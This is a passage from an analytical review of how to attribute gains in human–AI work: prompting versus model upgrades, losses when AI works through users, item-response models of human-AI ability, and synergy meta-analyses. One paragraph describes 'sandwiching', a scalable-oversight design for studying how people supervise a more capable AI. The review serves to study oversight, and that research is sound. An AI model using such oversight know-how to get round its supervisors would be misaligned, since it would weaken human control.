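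For example, if a user has skill $s = 0.5$ and a low cost of effort, $k = 0.01$, raising the model's capacity from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers their optimal effort from 18.1 to 12.9 and raises quality from 0.933 to 0.960. If the user had kept effort at 18.1, quality would have been 0.989. The model effect is therefore about twice the total gain, and the prompting effect is negative. Reducing effort is still the user's best choice, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the quality they give up.

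The appendix to the 2025 version derives the prompting effect of a small upgrade as

$$P = \frac{k}{\theta^2 s}\left(1 - \ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right)\right)$$

This turns negative at the same point, $\theta s = ek$. The appendix then proves that the prompting effect rises with skill when $k$ is small enough, but the proof requires $\theta s$ to exceed $e^2 k$, or about $7.4k$, where the effect is already negative. In that range, skilled users only lose less quality by easing off, rather than gaining more by adapting.

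The published version says only that optimal effort "may change", which is correct. But it still assumes that $k$ is close to zero, which implies that effort falls after an upgrade unless the model is extremely weak or the user extremely unskilled. The copying experiment instead found longer prompts and a positive prompting effect. Perhaps participants found effort more burdensome than the researchers assumed. I think it's more likely that adapting to DALL-E 3 mostly means learning which details it can draw, and the formula has no term for this learning.

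### Why the order of the changes matters

If the cost of effort rises to $k = 0.1$ and the other numbers stay the same, the upgrade raises optimal effort from 2.70 to 3.67 and quality from 0.33 to 0.60. There are two ways to get from the situation before the upgrade to the one after it.

If the model changes first, quality rises from 0.333 to 0.491 with the old effort, and then to 0.600 when the user adjusts. The model accounts for 59% of the gain. If effort changes first, quality rises from 0.333 to 0.423 on the old model, and then to 0.600 with the new one. The model accounts for 66%. Both calculations cover the whole gain, but they divide it differently because the formula multiplies effort by capacity, so additional effort raises quality more on the better model.

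The replay method changes the model first, then the prompts. Jahani and colleagues also ran the new prompts on the old model, so the split can be calculated with the prompts changed first. In the copying experiment, DALL-E 3 users' prompts improved results on DALL-E 2 by only 0.0020, or 12% of the total gain, which leaves 88% for the model. The users' share is therefore about half or about an eighth, depending on which change comes first. The lower figure is very uncertain because the 0.0020 gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

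| Model's share of the gain | Model changes first | User changes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 59% | 66% | 63% |
| Copying a picture | 51% | 88% | 70% |
| Designing a logo | 93% | 102% | 97% |

For logos, the model's share exceeds 100% if the prompts are changed before the model, because DALL-E 3 users' prompts did very slightly worse on DALL-E 2 than the original prompts did.

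The difference between two newer language models also depended on their instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed research papers under several sets of instructions. The older version recommended accepting more papers under every set, but the gap ranged from 43 to 79 percentage points. Accepting fewer papers is not necessarily an improvement, so these figures measure a difference in behaviour rather than a gain in quality.

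### Averaging over the orders

The last column of the table is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. It takes every order in which the changes could happen, works out what each change adds when its turn comes, and averages. With only two changes, the model's share is

$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q(\theta_2, x_1) - Q(\theta_1, x_1)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q(\theta_2, x_2) - Q(\theta_1, x_2)\right]$$

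where the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after the upgrade, and skill stays fixed. In the worked example this is the average of 0.158 and 0.177, or about 0.167, which is 63% of the gain.

Banks face the same difficulty when they want to know why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the full difference, but the amount credited to each input can change materially with the order of replacement. The Shapley value removes this dependence, so anyone with the same four measurements will calculate the same shares, and those shares still add up to the total.

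In the copying experiment, the new model alone produced a gain of 0.0084 and the new prompts alone produced 0.0020. Together they produced 0.0164, which is 0.0060 more than the sum of their separate gains. By rule, the Shapley value credits half of this extra gain to the model and half to the prompts. The data don't require an equal split, because the extra gain depended on having both detailed prompts and a model that could follow them.

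Equal shares are justified by axioms. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) lists four, including efficiency (the shares add up to the total), irrelevance (a change that never makes a difference gets nothing) and symmetry (two changes with the same effects get the same share). Symmetry is debatable here because people adapt their prompts in response to the model change, so the two changes do not have the same standing. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) discusses asymmetric versions and allows a weighted average over orders. Giving all the weight to the order in which the model changes first restores the original split of 51% to 49%.

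The choice of scale is another convention. In Jahani and colleagues' formula, $\ln(-\ln(1-Q))$ equals $\ln\theta + \ln s + \ln x$, so on that scale the contributions add and the order in which they are counted makes no difference. In the worked example, the model's share on this scale is about 63%, as it was with the Shapley value, though the two can differ in other cases. Few people would measure the quality of a picture this way, but CLIP similarity scores have no natural scale either.

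For a practical decision, the figure from one of the original orders is usually more useful than the average. A company that wants to know what it will gain by upgrading its model and leaving its prompts alone needs the 0.0084. Someone deciding whether to retrain staff after the upgrade needs the further 0.0080. The average of 0.0114 is a way of assigning credit and doesn't help with either decision. Reporting the two separate gains and the 0.0060 alongside it lets readers assign the credit differently.

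Adding a third change, such as a new interface, would require eight combinations instead of four, and each further change doubles the number. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) needed 128 combinations to divide a medical treatment's effect among seven components. That study could estimate them statistically, whereas a replay experiment has to generate and score new outputs for each one.

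## What is lost between the AI alone and the AI with a user

Replaying prompts compares two models. Another group of studies keeps one model and compares how it does alone with how it does through a user. Researchers first give the AI a task written out in full and score its answer. Then they give the task to a user, who has to get the AI's help through conversation, and score the outcome again. If the two scores are $s_{\text{alone}}$ and $s_{\text{user}}$, the loss is

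$$L = s_{\text{alone}} - s_{\text{user}}$$

The model and the task are the same both times, so it is natural to read $L$ as what went missing in communication.

$L$ resembles the steerability gap, but its baseline is what the model produces from one particular description of the task, which may not be the best the model can do. A user who describes the task better than the test's writer did, or who corrects the AI's mistakes, can therefore make $L$ negative.

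An earlier form of the design is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues built a research programme on it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. Participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and researchers later compare those answers with the experts'. The aim was to find ways for people to supervise an AI more capable than they are, so the researchers would revise the method and repeat the experiment. The simplest method, asking the model questions in conversation, worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two sets of hard questions. The newer studies mostly skip the revision and measure how well users do with an existing chatbot.

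### Describing symptoms to a chatbot

In one medical study, the loss was more than 60 percentage points. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public judged medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, according to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

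The second score measured the participants' own answers, which could be wrong because a participant left out a symptom, the model misread a complete description, or the participant passed over a correct suggestion. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return. Thirty conversations are enough to show that both problems occur, but too few to estimate how much each contributed to the 60-point gap.

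A participant who leaves out a symptom may not be entirely at fault. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and doctors are supposed to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* points out that test cases reach the model already formulated, and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. If the history is usually enough to reach the diagnosis, then whoever writes a tidy case description has already done a good part of the diagnosing, and the 94.9% measures performance on an easier task than diagnosing a patient.

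On this view, some of the 60 points are a shortfall in the AI's ability. A model that doesn't ask about a missing symptom lacks a skill that doctors have, and testing the AI alone cannot detect this because the description in that test is complete. Johnston's scheme would still count the failure under controllability, since the goal and the facts did not get across. But informing patients better and making the model ask better questions are different remedies, and $L$ does not indicate which to work on.

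### Giving the instructions in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, removed the problem of users who leave things out. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for his snowball fight, and each later message adds at most one fact. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation.

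The researchers tested 15 models and ran every version of every instruction ten times. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces, even though the model could then make several attempts. The conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and the rewording might have lost information. To check, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. Models then scored 95.1% of what they scored with the original wording. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading the information over a conversation, and only a small part comes from rewording.

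They then asked whether the models had become less able or less consistent. Each of the ten runs has a score from 0 to 100, and three numbers summarise them:

- $\overline{P}$ is the average score.
- $A$, the aptitude, is the 90th percentile, or roughly how well the model does in a good run.
- $U$, the unreliability, is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the distance between a good run and a bad one.

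Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the loss is mostly a loss of reliability.

Their definitions favor that conclusion. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, so each run scores either 0 or 100. With ten runs, $A$ is 100 if at least two succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete instruction, but in only two when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 20 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. High aptitude means the model can still produce a correct answer, but the average matters more to someone who has only one conversation.

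Laban and Hayashi suggest that the causes lie mostly with the models. Models tend to propose a full answer before they have all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on their own earlier mistakes. Two further versions of the experiment support this, one in which each message repeated all the earlier pieces and one in which the user repeated everything once at the end. The table gives average scores over four of the tasks.

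| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the final message contains every piece of information, much as in the second row, but comes at the end of a long conversation. GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower there than when the same information opened a new conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so its own earlier answers probably lowered its score.

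Laban and Hayashi advise users to restart when a conversation goes wrong and to put everything they have said into one message. This makes the loss harder to attribute, because the model's behaviour causes it but a user who knows to restart this way can avoid much of it. The experiment kept the user's behaviour fixed, so it could not measure how much a skilled user would recover.

Splitting a task across several messages doesn't always lower performance. When the researchers had two models translate a document a couple of sentences at a time, the scores stayed about the same, presumably because a model can translate each sentence without waiting for the next. Performance seems to drop only when a later message changes the whole answer.

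### Guiding a user who holds some of the controls

In technical support, an AI has to find out what is wrong and may also have to get the customer to fix it. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built a test around a phone company whose customers have trouble with their service. The AI agent can look up an account and switch on roaming, but only the user can look at the phone's screen or turn off airplane mode. A language model plays the user and operates a simulated phone.

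The formal model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Here this means that two players take turns, each sees only part of the situation, and both receive the same reward, which depends on whether the phone ends up working. The researchers compared three versions of 114 such tasks:

- In the standard version, the agent talks to the user and guides them.
- In the no-user version, the agent gets a ticket that summarises the problem and says what counts as success, and it operates the phone itself.
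- In the known-plan version, the agent gets the exact list of steps for both sides and only has to carry them out with the user.

In the standard version, the OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved 34% and 42% of tasks. Guiding a user instead of working alone lowered success by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, apparently in percentage points. Knowing the plan helped both models, especially o4-mini. Difficulty working out what to do and difficulty getting a user to do it therefore both caused failures.

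Barres and colleagues attribute the drop from the no-user version to communication and coordination, but the no-user version changes two things at once. The agent receives a ticket, so it doesn't have to find out what the problem is, and it controls the phone directly, so it doesn't have to tell the user what to do. Only the first concerns getting the user's goal to the AI, which is what Johnston meant by controllability. Testing an agent that receives the ticket but still has to guide the user would separate the two effects.

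A small loss can mean that the AI performs poorly even without a user. When a task needed more than seven actions, agents with a user almost never succeeded. Yet the difference between the standard and no-user versions narrowed from 30 or 40 points on the shorter tasks to less than 20. The agents often failed the longer tasks even with full control, so adding a user could not lower their success rate by much.

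### Simulated users and real ones

Both experiments used a language model in place of a person. This makes it possible to run thousands of identical conversations, but the simulated user may cause some of the measured loss. Barres and colleagues had people check 50 of the phone-support conversations, and in three of them the simulated user had made the task impossible. If that rate is typical, up to about a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop could be caused by the simulator. The rate was twice as high in the older retail tasks, which constrain the user less.

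*UserProxyBench* (2026) lists other ways a simulated user can spoil a test, such as leaking information, making up facts about its situation or stopping early. Leaking information makes the agent's job easier, while stopping early can make it harder.

Laban and Hayashi expected simulation to understate the loss, because their simulated users always eventually provided all the information and never gave up in frustration. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives this some support. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less often when things went wrong. But in the retail tests described in *Lost in Simulation*, results with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it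 on the hardest ones. Changing which language model played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that simulated patients in the medical study were a poor guide to what happened with real participants. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, expect simulated users to underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the variety of real people. They would use simulation for quick comparisons during development, and real participants for systems close to release. That seems right for measuring $L$ as well, because a simulation can show that a model handles piecemeal information badly, but not how often real people give information that way.

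### When the task needs hands

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. They randomly assigned 153 novices to have either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of procedures.

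This result is much less informative than it looks, because the ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the study expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group to finish. Because so few participants finished, they also looked at partial progress, where the language model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks after the fact, the estimated success rate was about 1.4 times as high with language models, but the interval again included no benefit.

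Language models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but those scores and the novices' results come from different tasks, so the gap between them should not be treated as another case of $L$. The written tests often ask questions in technical language that an expert chose, and no chatbot can take the laboratory test alone. A beginner who receives perfect instructions can still have hands too unsteady to follow them well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model, perhaps because a video shows the movements.

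Some of the difficulty was probably in communication. Four in ten participants with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have shown the model what was going wrong. Yet on the task where the researchers could check this, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably more successful. On another task, the models themselves often gave wrong answers, which is a lack of ability. Hong and colleagues say it is a challenge for later studies to separate the novices' difficulty in using the models from the limits of the written tests.

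*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on biology problems that people solve at a computer, with no manual work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, and poor manual skill cannot explain this loss. The benefit from the models was much larger than in the laboratory, which suggests that manual skill held people back there, though the problems also differed in other ways.

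### Results with newer models

Whether the loss has shrunk depends on the test. Laban's team repeated the piecemeal experiment with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%.

Two studies from September 2026 also found that the loss persists. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse with piecemeal instructions. The losses were fairly large for every model on database queries and software commands, but varied more between models on code and maths. The models that did best with complete instructions were not the ones that lost least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, and found that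 some loss remained with every search method tested. Rewording is itself a problem for these systems, because a question in pieces can lead the search to different documents even when its meaning is the same.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait until they had the whole request, then answer as if they had received it all at once. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from 44.7% to 71.7% accuracy on instructions given in pieces. It did almost as well, at 70.1%, when it learned from its own examples of waiting instead of examples that GPT-4o mini had written. The right answers already came from the model itself, so the training changed the timing of its answers more than its knowledge. The simulated users communicated no better than before, which is good evidence that the model caused this part of the loss.

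In medicine, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The older GPT-4o's fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, but remained lower than GPT-5's. These figures are not directly comparable with Bean and colleagues' result, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. There seems to be no published repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

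The phone-support test shows the greatest improvement. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a public ranking, lists a score of 99.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the version with a user. Even without a new test of the agent alone, we can tell that having to guide the user lowers the score by at most 0.7 points, because no score can exceed 100%. But the companies report these scores themselves, and nobody has verified them. The test may also have changed since 2025, because a score that high would be surprising if the simulated user still ruined 6% of the conversations. And the user is still a language model, which is likely to respond more patiently and give more information than most people with a broken phone.

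## When the person does part of the work

In everyday use, the person often supplies part of the solution as well as the goal. For instance, a programmer may fix a bug in code the AI wrote. A good result may then reflect the person's skill at using the AI, or just their skill at the task.

The formula for the producibility and steerability gaps doesn't work when the person does part of the work, because it is only valid if the AI could have produced the final result. Suppose the biologist from the earlier example gets a drawing that scores 7 out of 10, then raises the score to 9 by correcting the labels by hand. The best drawing the AI could have made scores 8, so the steerability gap is $8 - 9 = -1$. A negative gap would mean that the biologist steered the AI better than perfectly, but the score exceeded 8 because of the corrections made by hand.

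At the extreme, the person and the AI each score 0 alone, and the two together score 1. For example, someone with a broken boiler can see and touch it but doesn't know how to mend it, while a chatbot knows how but can't see or touch anything, and together they mend it. Because neither achieves anything without the other, these scores are consistent with any division of the credit, even giving all of it to the chatbot. The Shapley value gives them half each, but only because its rules require equal shares when the scores are symmetrical.

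Ratios of scores don't help either. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) defines a Dependency Ratio as the AI's solo score divided by the pair's score. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives a Human Reliance Index. In the boiler example, the chatbot scores 0 alone, so the ratio is 0 and the index is 1, which seems to give the owner all the credit. The same calculation with the owner's solo score would give the chatbot all the credit. Di Santi and Florida warn against reading the ratio as a share, since it exceeds 1 whenever the pair does worse than the AI alone.

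Another option is to leave the joint part undivided and report it separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, do this with information, meaning how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $H$ is the person's contribution, $A$ the AI's and $Y$ the outcome, then

$$I(H,A;Y) = \text{Un}(H) + \text{Un}(A) + \text{Red}(H,A;Y) + \text{Syn}(H,A;Y)$$

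- $I(H,A;Y)$ is the information that the two contributions together give about the outcome.
- $\text{Un}(H)$ and $\text{Un}(A)$ are the parts that only the person's contribution or only the AI's contribution gives.
- $\text{Red}(H,A;Y)$ is the redundant part, which either contribution gives without the other.
- $\text{Syn}(H,A;Y)$ is the synergistic part, which appears only when both contributions are known.

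A hallway light with a switch at each end shows what the last term means. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. If the person and the AI each set one switch by tossing a coin, you need both positions to work out whether the light is on, since one alone doesn't improve your guess. All of the information about the light is synergistic, and the formula doesn't assign any of it to the person or the AI.

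### Separating ability from difficulty

Most cases are less extreme, and researchers can learn more by having many people answer many questions, some alone and some with an AI. Comparing percentages of correct answers would be misleading, because people who happened to get harder questions would look less able. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from test difficulty.

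The simplest version gives each person $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $b_j$, both on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Suppose Ana gets 73% of questions of difficulty 0 right, and Ben gets 50% of questions of difficulty 2 right. Ben's ability is 2 and Ana's is 1, even though Ana has the higher percentage.

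Researchers don't know the difficulties in advance, so they estimate them together with the abilities, by finding the values that best explain which questions each person got right. This works only if the sets of questions people answer overlap enough to connect all the sets. Researchers also have to choose where zero lies, for instance at the average difficulty, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged.

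Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI*, had already used item response theory to study how people perceive AI teammates. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied it to what people achieve with an AI. They gave each person a second ability, $\kappa_i$, for working with one. A minimal model of this kind uses the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

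$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \begin{cases} \theta_i - b_j & \text{alone} \\ \kappa_i - b_j & \text{with the AI} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the earlier formula rearranged. The difference $\kappa_i - \theta_i$ is how much the AI helps person $i$, after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Comparing several AI models would require another term for each model. Riedl and Weidmann's own model is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability. It also allows for changes in how a user behaves from moment to moment.

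Equal gains in ability can look very different in percentages. If the AI raises someone's ability by 1.5, their chances change as follows.

| Question | Alone | With the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units below their solo ability | 88% | 97% | 9 |
| Equal to their solo ability | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| Two units above their solo ability | 12% | 38% | 26 |

There is little room to improve on easy questions. How much room there is also depends on the person, because a question that is easy for a strong participant may be moderately hard for a weak one.

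### What people gain, and why

Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 participants who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. According to their summary, GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. People with high solo ability did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained most. If that gain is measured in percentage points, the ceiling in the table above may explain part of it.

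They call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person alone. MIT researchers call this augmentation, and keep "synergy" for a pair that does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A pair could score 29 points higher than the person alone and still do worse than GPT-4o alone.

The data came from an existing benchmark, probably *ChatBench* (2025), which covers the same subjects. *ChatBench* uses 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, and records the accuracy of two models alone, people alone, and people in conversation with a model. The accuracy of a model alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

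If participants handed over the questions and copied the answers, $\kappa$ would measure the AI and not the person. Riedl and Rosas report two checks on this. Copying would produce gains only on questions the AI could solve alone, but participants also did better with the AI on questions it could not solve alone, by 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). If these are log-odds, someone with a 20% chance of answering correctly alone would have about a 36% chance with the AI. The people who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

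So copying is not the whole explanation. But an AI that fails a question alone may succeed in conversation, because the user can ask whether it is sure and get a second attempt. The AI would then have supplied the whole solution, and the user's question would have taken no skill. Some participants also switched from a wrong solo answer to a right one with the AI, but a second look at a multiple-choice question may help even without an AI. Riedl and Rosas treat the remaining gain as evidence of synergy in their informational sense. They include cases where the AI only reminds people of something they already knew because, they argue, the knowledge didn't surface until the two interacted.

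The two abilities seem to be different. A model with separate values for $\theta$ and $\kappa$ predicted answers better than a model with one ability, by about five standard errors. That fits Anand and Idan's finding that grades did not predict who gained from a language model.

It is harder to say what $\kappa$ consists of. Riedl and Rosas mention deciding when to delegate, questioning the AI, and relying on its answers only as far as they deserve. Like the skill Anand and Idan measured, these abilities combine communicating a goal with judging the answers. The goal in Riedl and Rosas's experiment was also unusually easy to communicate, because participants had to answer a written question and could pass it on to the AI word for word. A high $\kappa$ may therefore be only weak evidence of how well someone would explain a goal of their own.

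### Perspective-taking

Riedl and Weidmann found that people with better theory of mind, the ability to infer and adapt to others' perspectives, did better with the AI but no better alone. This ability could help because someone who considers what information the AI lacks is more likely to provide it.

The correlation doesn't show that perspective-taking causes the success. But perspective-taking predicts success only with the AI, so traits that help people with or without the AI, such as general intelligence, are an unlikely explanation. A trait that matters mainly in conversation, such as skill at clear writing or patience with chatbots, might still explain the correlation. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking. Fixed traits can't explain that, but people may write more considerate messages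 when a question interests them or when the conversation is already going well. An experiment that trained a random subset of participants in perspective-taking would be much better evidence.

Riedl and Rosas go further and say that AI brings no benefit to people whose perspective-taking is zero. They estimate the benefit at −0.07 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.70. That interval ranges from more than halving the odds of a correct answer to doubling them, so the data are compatible with a large benefit.

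Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers who judged their own ability accurately made better use of AI assistance. Accurate self-judgment helps people decide whether to use their own answer or the AI's, so it could raise $\kappa$ without improving their prompts.

The part of the model that describes the AI is less well supported. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that such methods can distort conclusions about AI when few AI models are tested. Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people but only two AI models, which is enough to compare those two but far too few to learn how $\kappa$ depends on the AI in general.

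### Do pairs beat their better member?

Augmentation and synergy can have opposite signs. If a person alone scores 50, an AI alone scores 80 and the two together score 75, augmentation is +25 and synergy is −5. The person has good reason to use the AI, even though the AI would score higher alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 74 studies that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Pairs usually did better than people alone, according to *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, a Design Meets AI newsletter about the results. On average, though, they did worse than the better of the two working alone.

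Pairs of a person and an AI tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an example from MIT Sloan, people identified birds from photographs with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Malone suggests that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at judging whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. A person who is worse than the AI makes the same decision with less knowledge, and may overrule correct answers.

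Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, replied that most of these studies gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 decisions, and participants were never told whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included such feedback in any condition. Berger and colleagues reanalysed all the studies, and their results are below. Synergy is measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the person and AI together did better than either did alone.

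| Conditions | Number of results | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explained its answers, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explained its answers, feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance, which is the clearest result. This may be because an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing, and without feedback the person never learns that it was wrong. With feedback, the averages are positive, but both intervals include zero.

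No study in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave feedback may also have used different tasks or recruited more committed participants. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues added Vaccaro and colleagues' moderators one at a time, but ten studies are too few to rule out every other difference as the explanation. In three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they got useful signals about its reliability. Following a better AI more closely brings the pair up to the AI's level, but to exceed it, the person also has to recognise when the AI is wrong.

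### Newer results

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well three kinds of team checked whether published social science can be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams of people without AI. A person and an AI together usually outperform the person alone (augmentation), but these teams did not. The journal accepted the paper in March 2026, so the teams must have used models released before then.

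Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for synergy in harder material, including graduate-level science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be deceiving someone else. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered the questions separately. A program then chose one of the two answers according to how confident each side was. On 952 test questions, the results were:

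| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 43.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Choice between people and GPT-5-mini | 69.3% |

Combining the answers gained 0.4 points. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a program that always chose the better of the two answers would have reached 77.8%. The actual program achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

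This fits the conditions that Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) set out in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. People who are worse than a model at a task can still improve the combined decisions if the two find different cases difficult and if each side's confidence matches its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that people and the AI made different mistakes, but confidence was a poor guide to which of them was wrong.

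Xu and colleagues also tried helping people on the questions where the AI was least confident, by showing them the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So they improved mostly by adopting good suggestions, and there is little evidence that they caught the AI's mistakes.

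In another version, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve the detection of deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, while the evidence of deception was in how the AI in that conversation behaved.

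The division of work also matters in writing. Chen and Chan (2024), whose study Kulveit and colleagues describe, had people use a language model either as a ghostwriter or for feedback on their own drafts. Feedback brought non-experts closer to the experts' quality. Ghostwriting made the experts' work worse, because the model's draft anchored them. A person's ability with an AI may therefore vary with how they work together, so using a single $\kappa$ for each person is a simplification.

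### Scoring pairs instead of models

If a model's score alone doesn't predict how well people will do with it, there is a case for testing the person and the model together. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this mainly because benchmarks steer development. A benchmark that compares an AI with a person rewards developers for replacing the person and gives them little reason to build an AI that asks good questions, admits uncertainty or helps people learn. Kulveit and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail.

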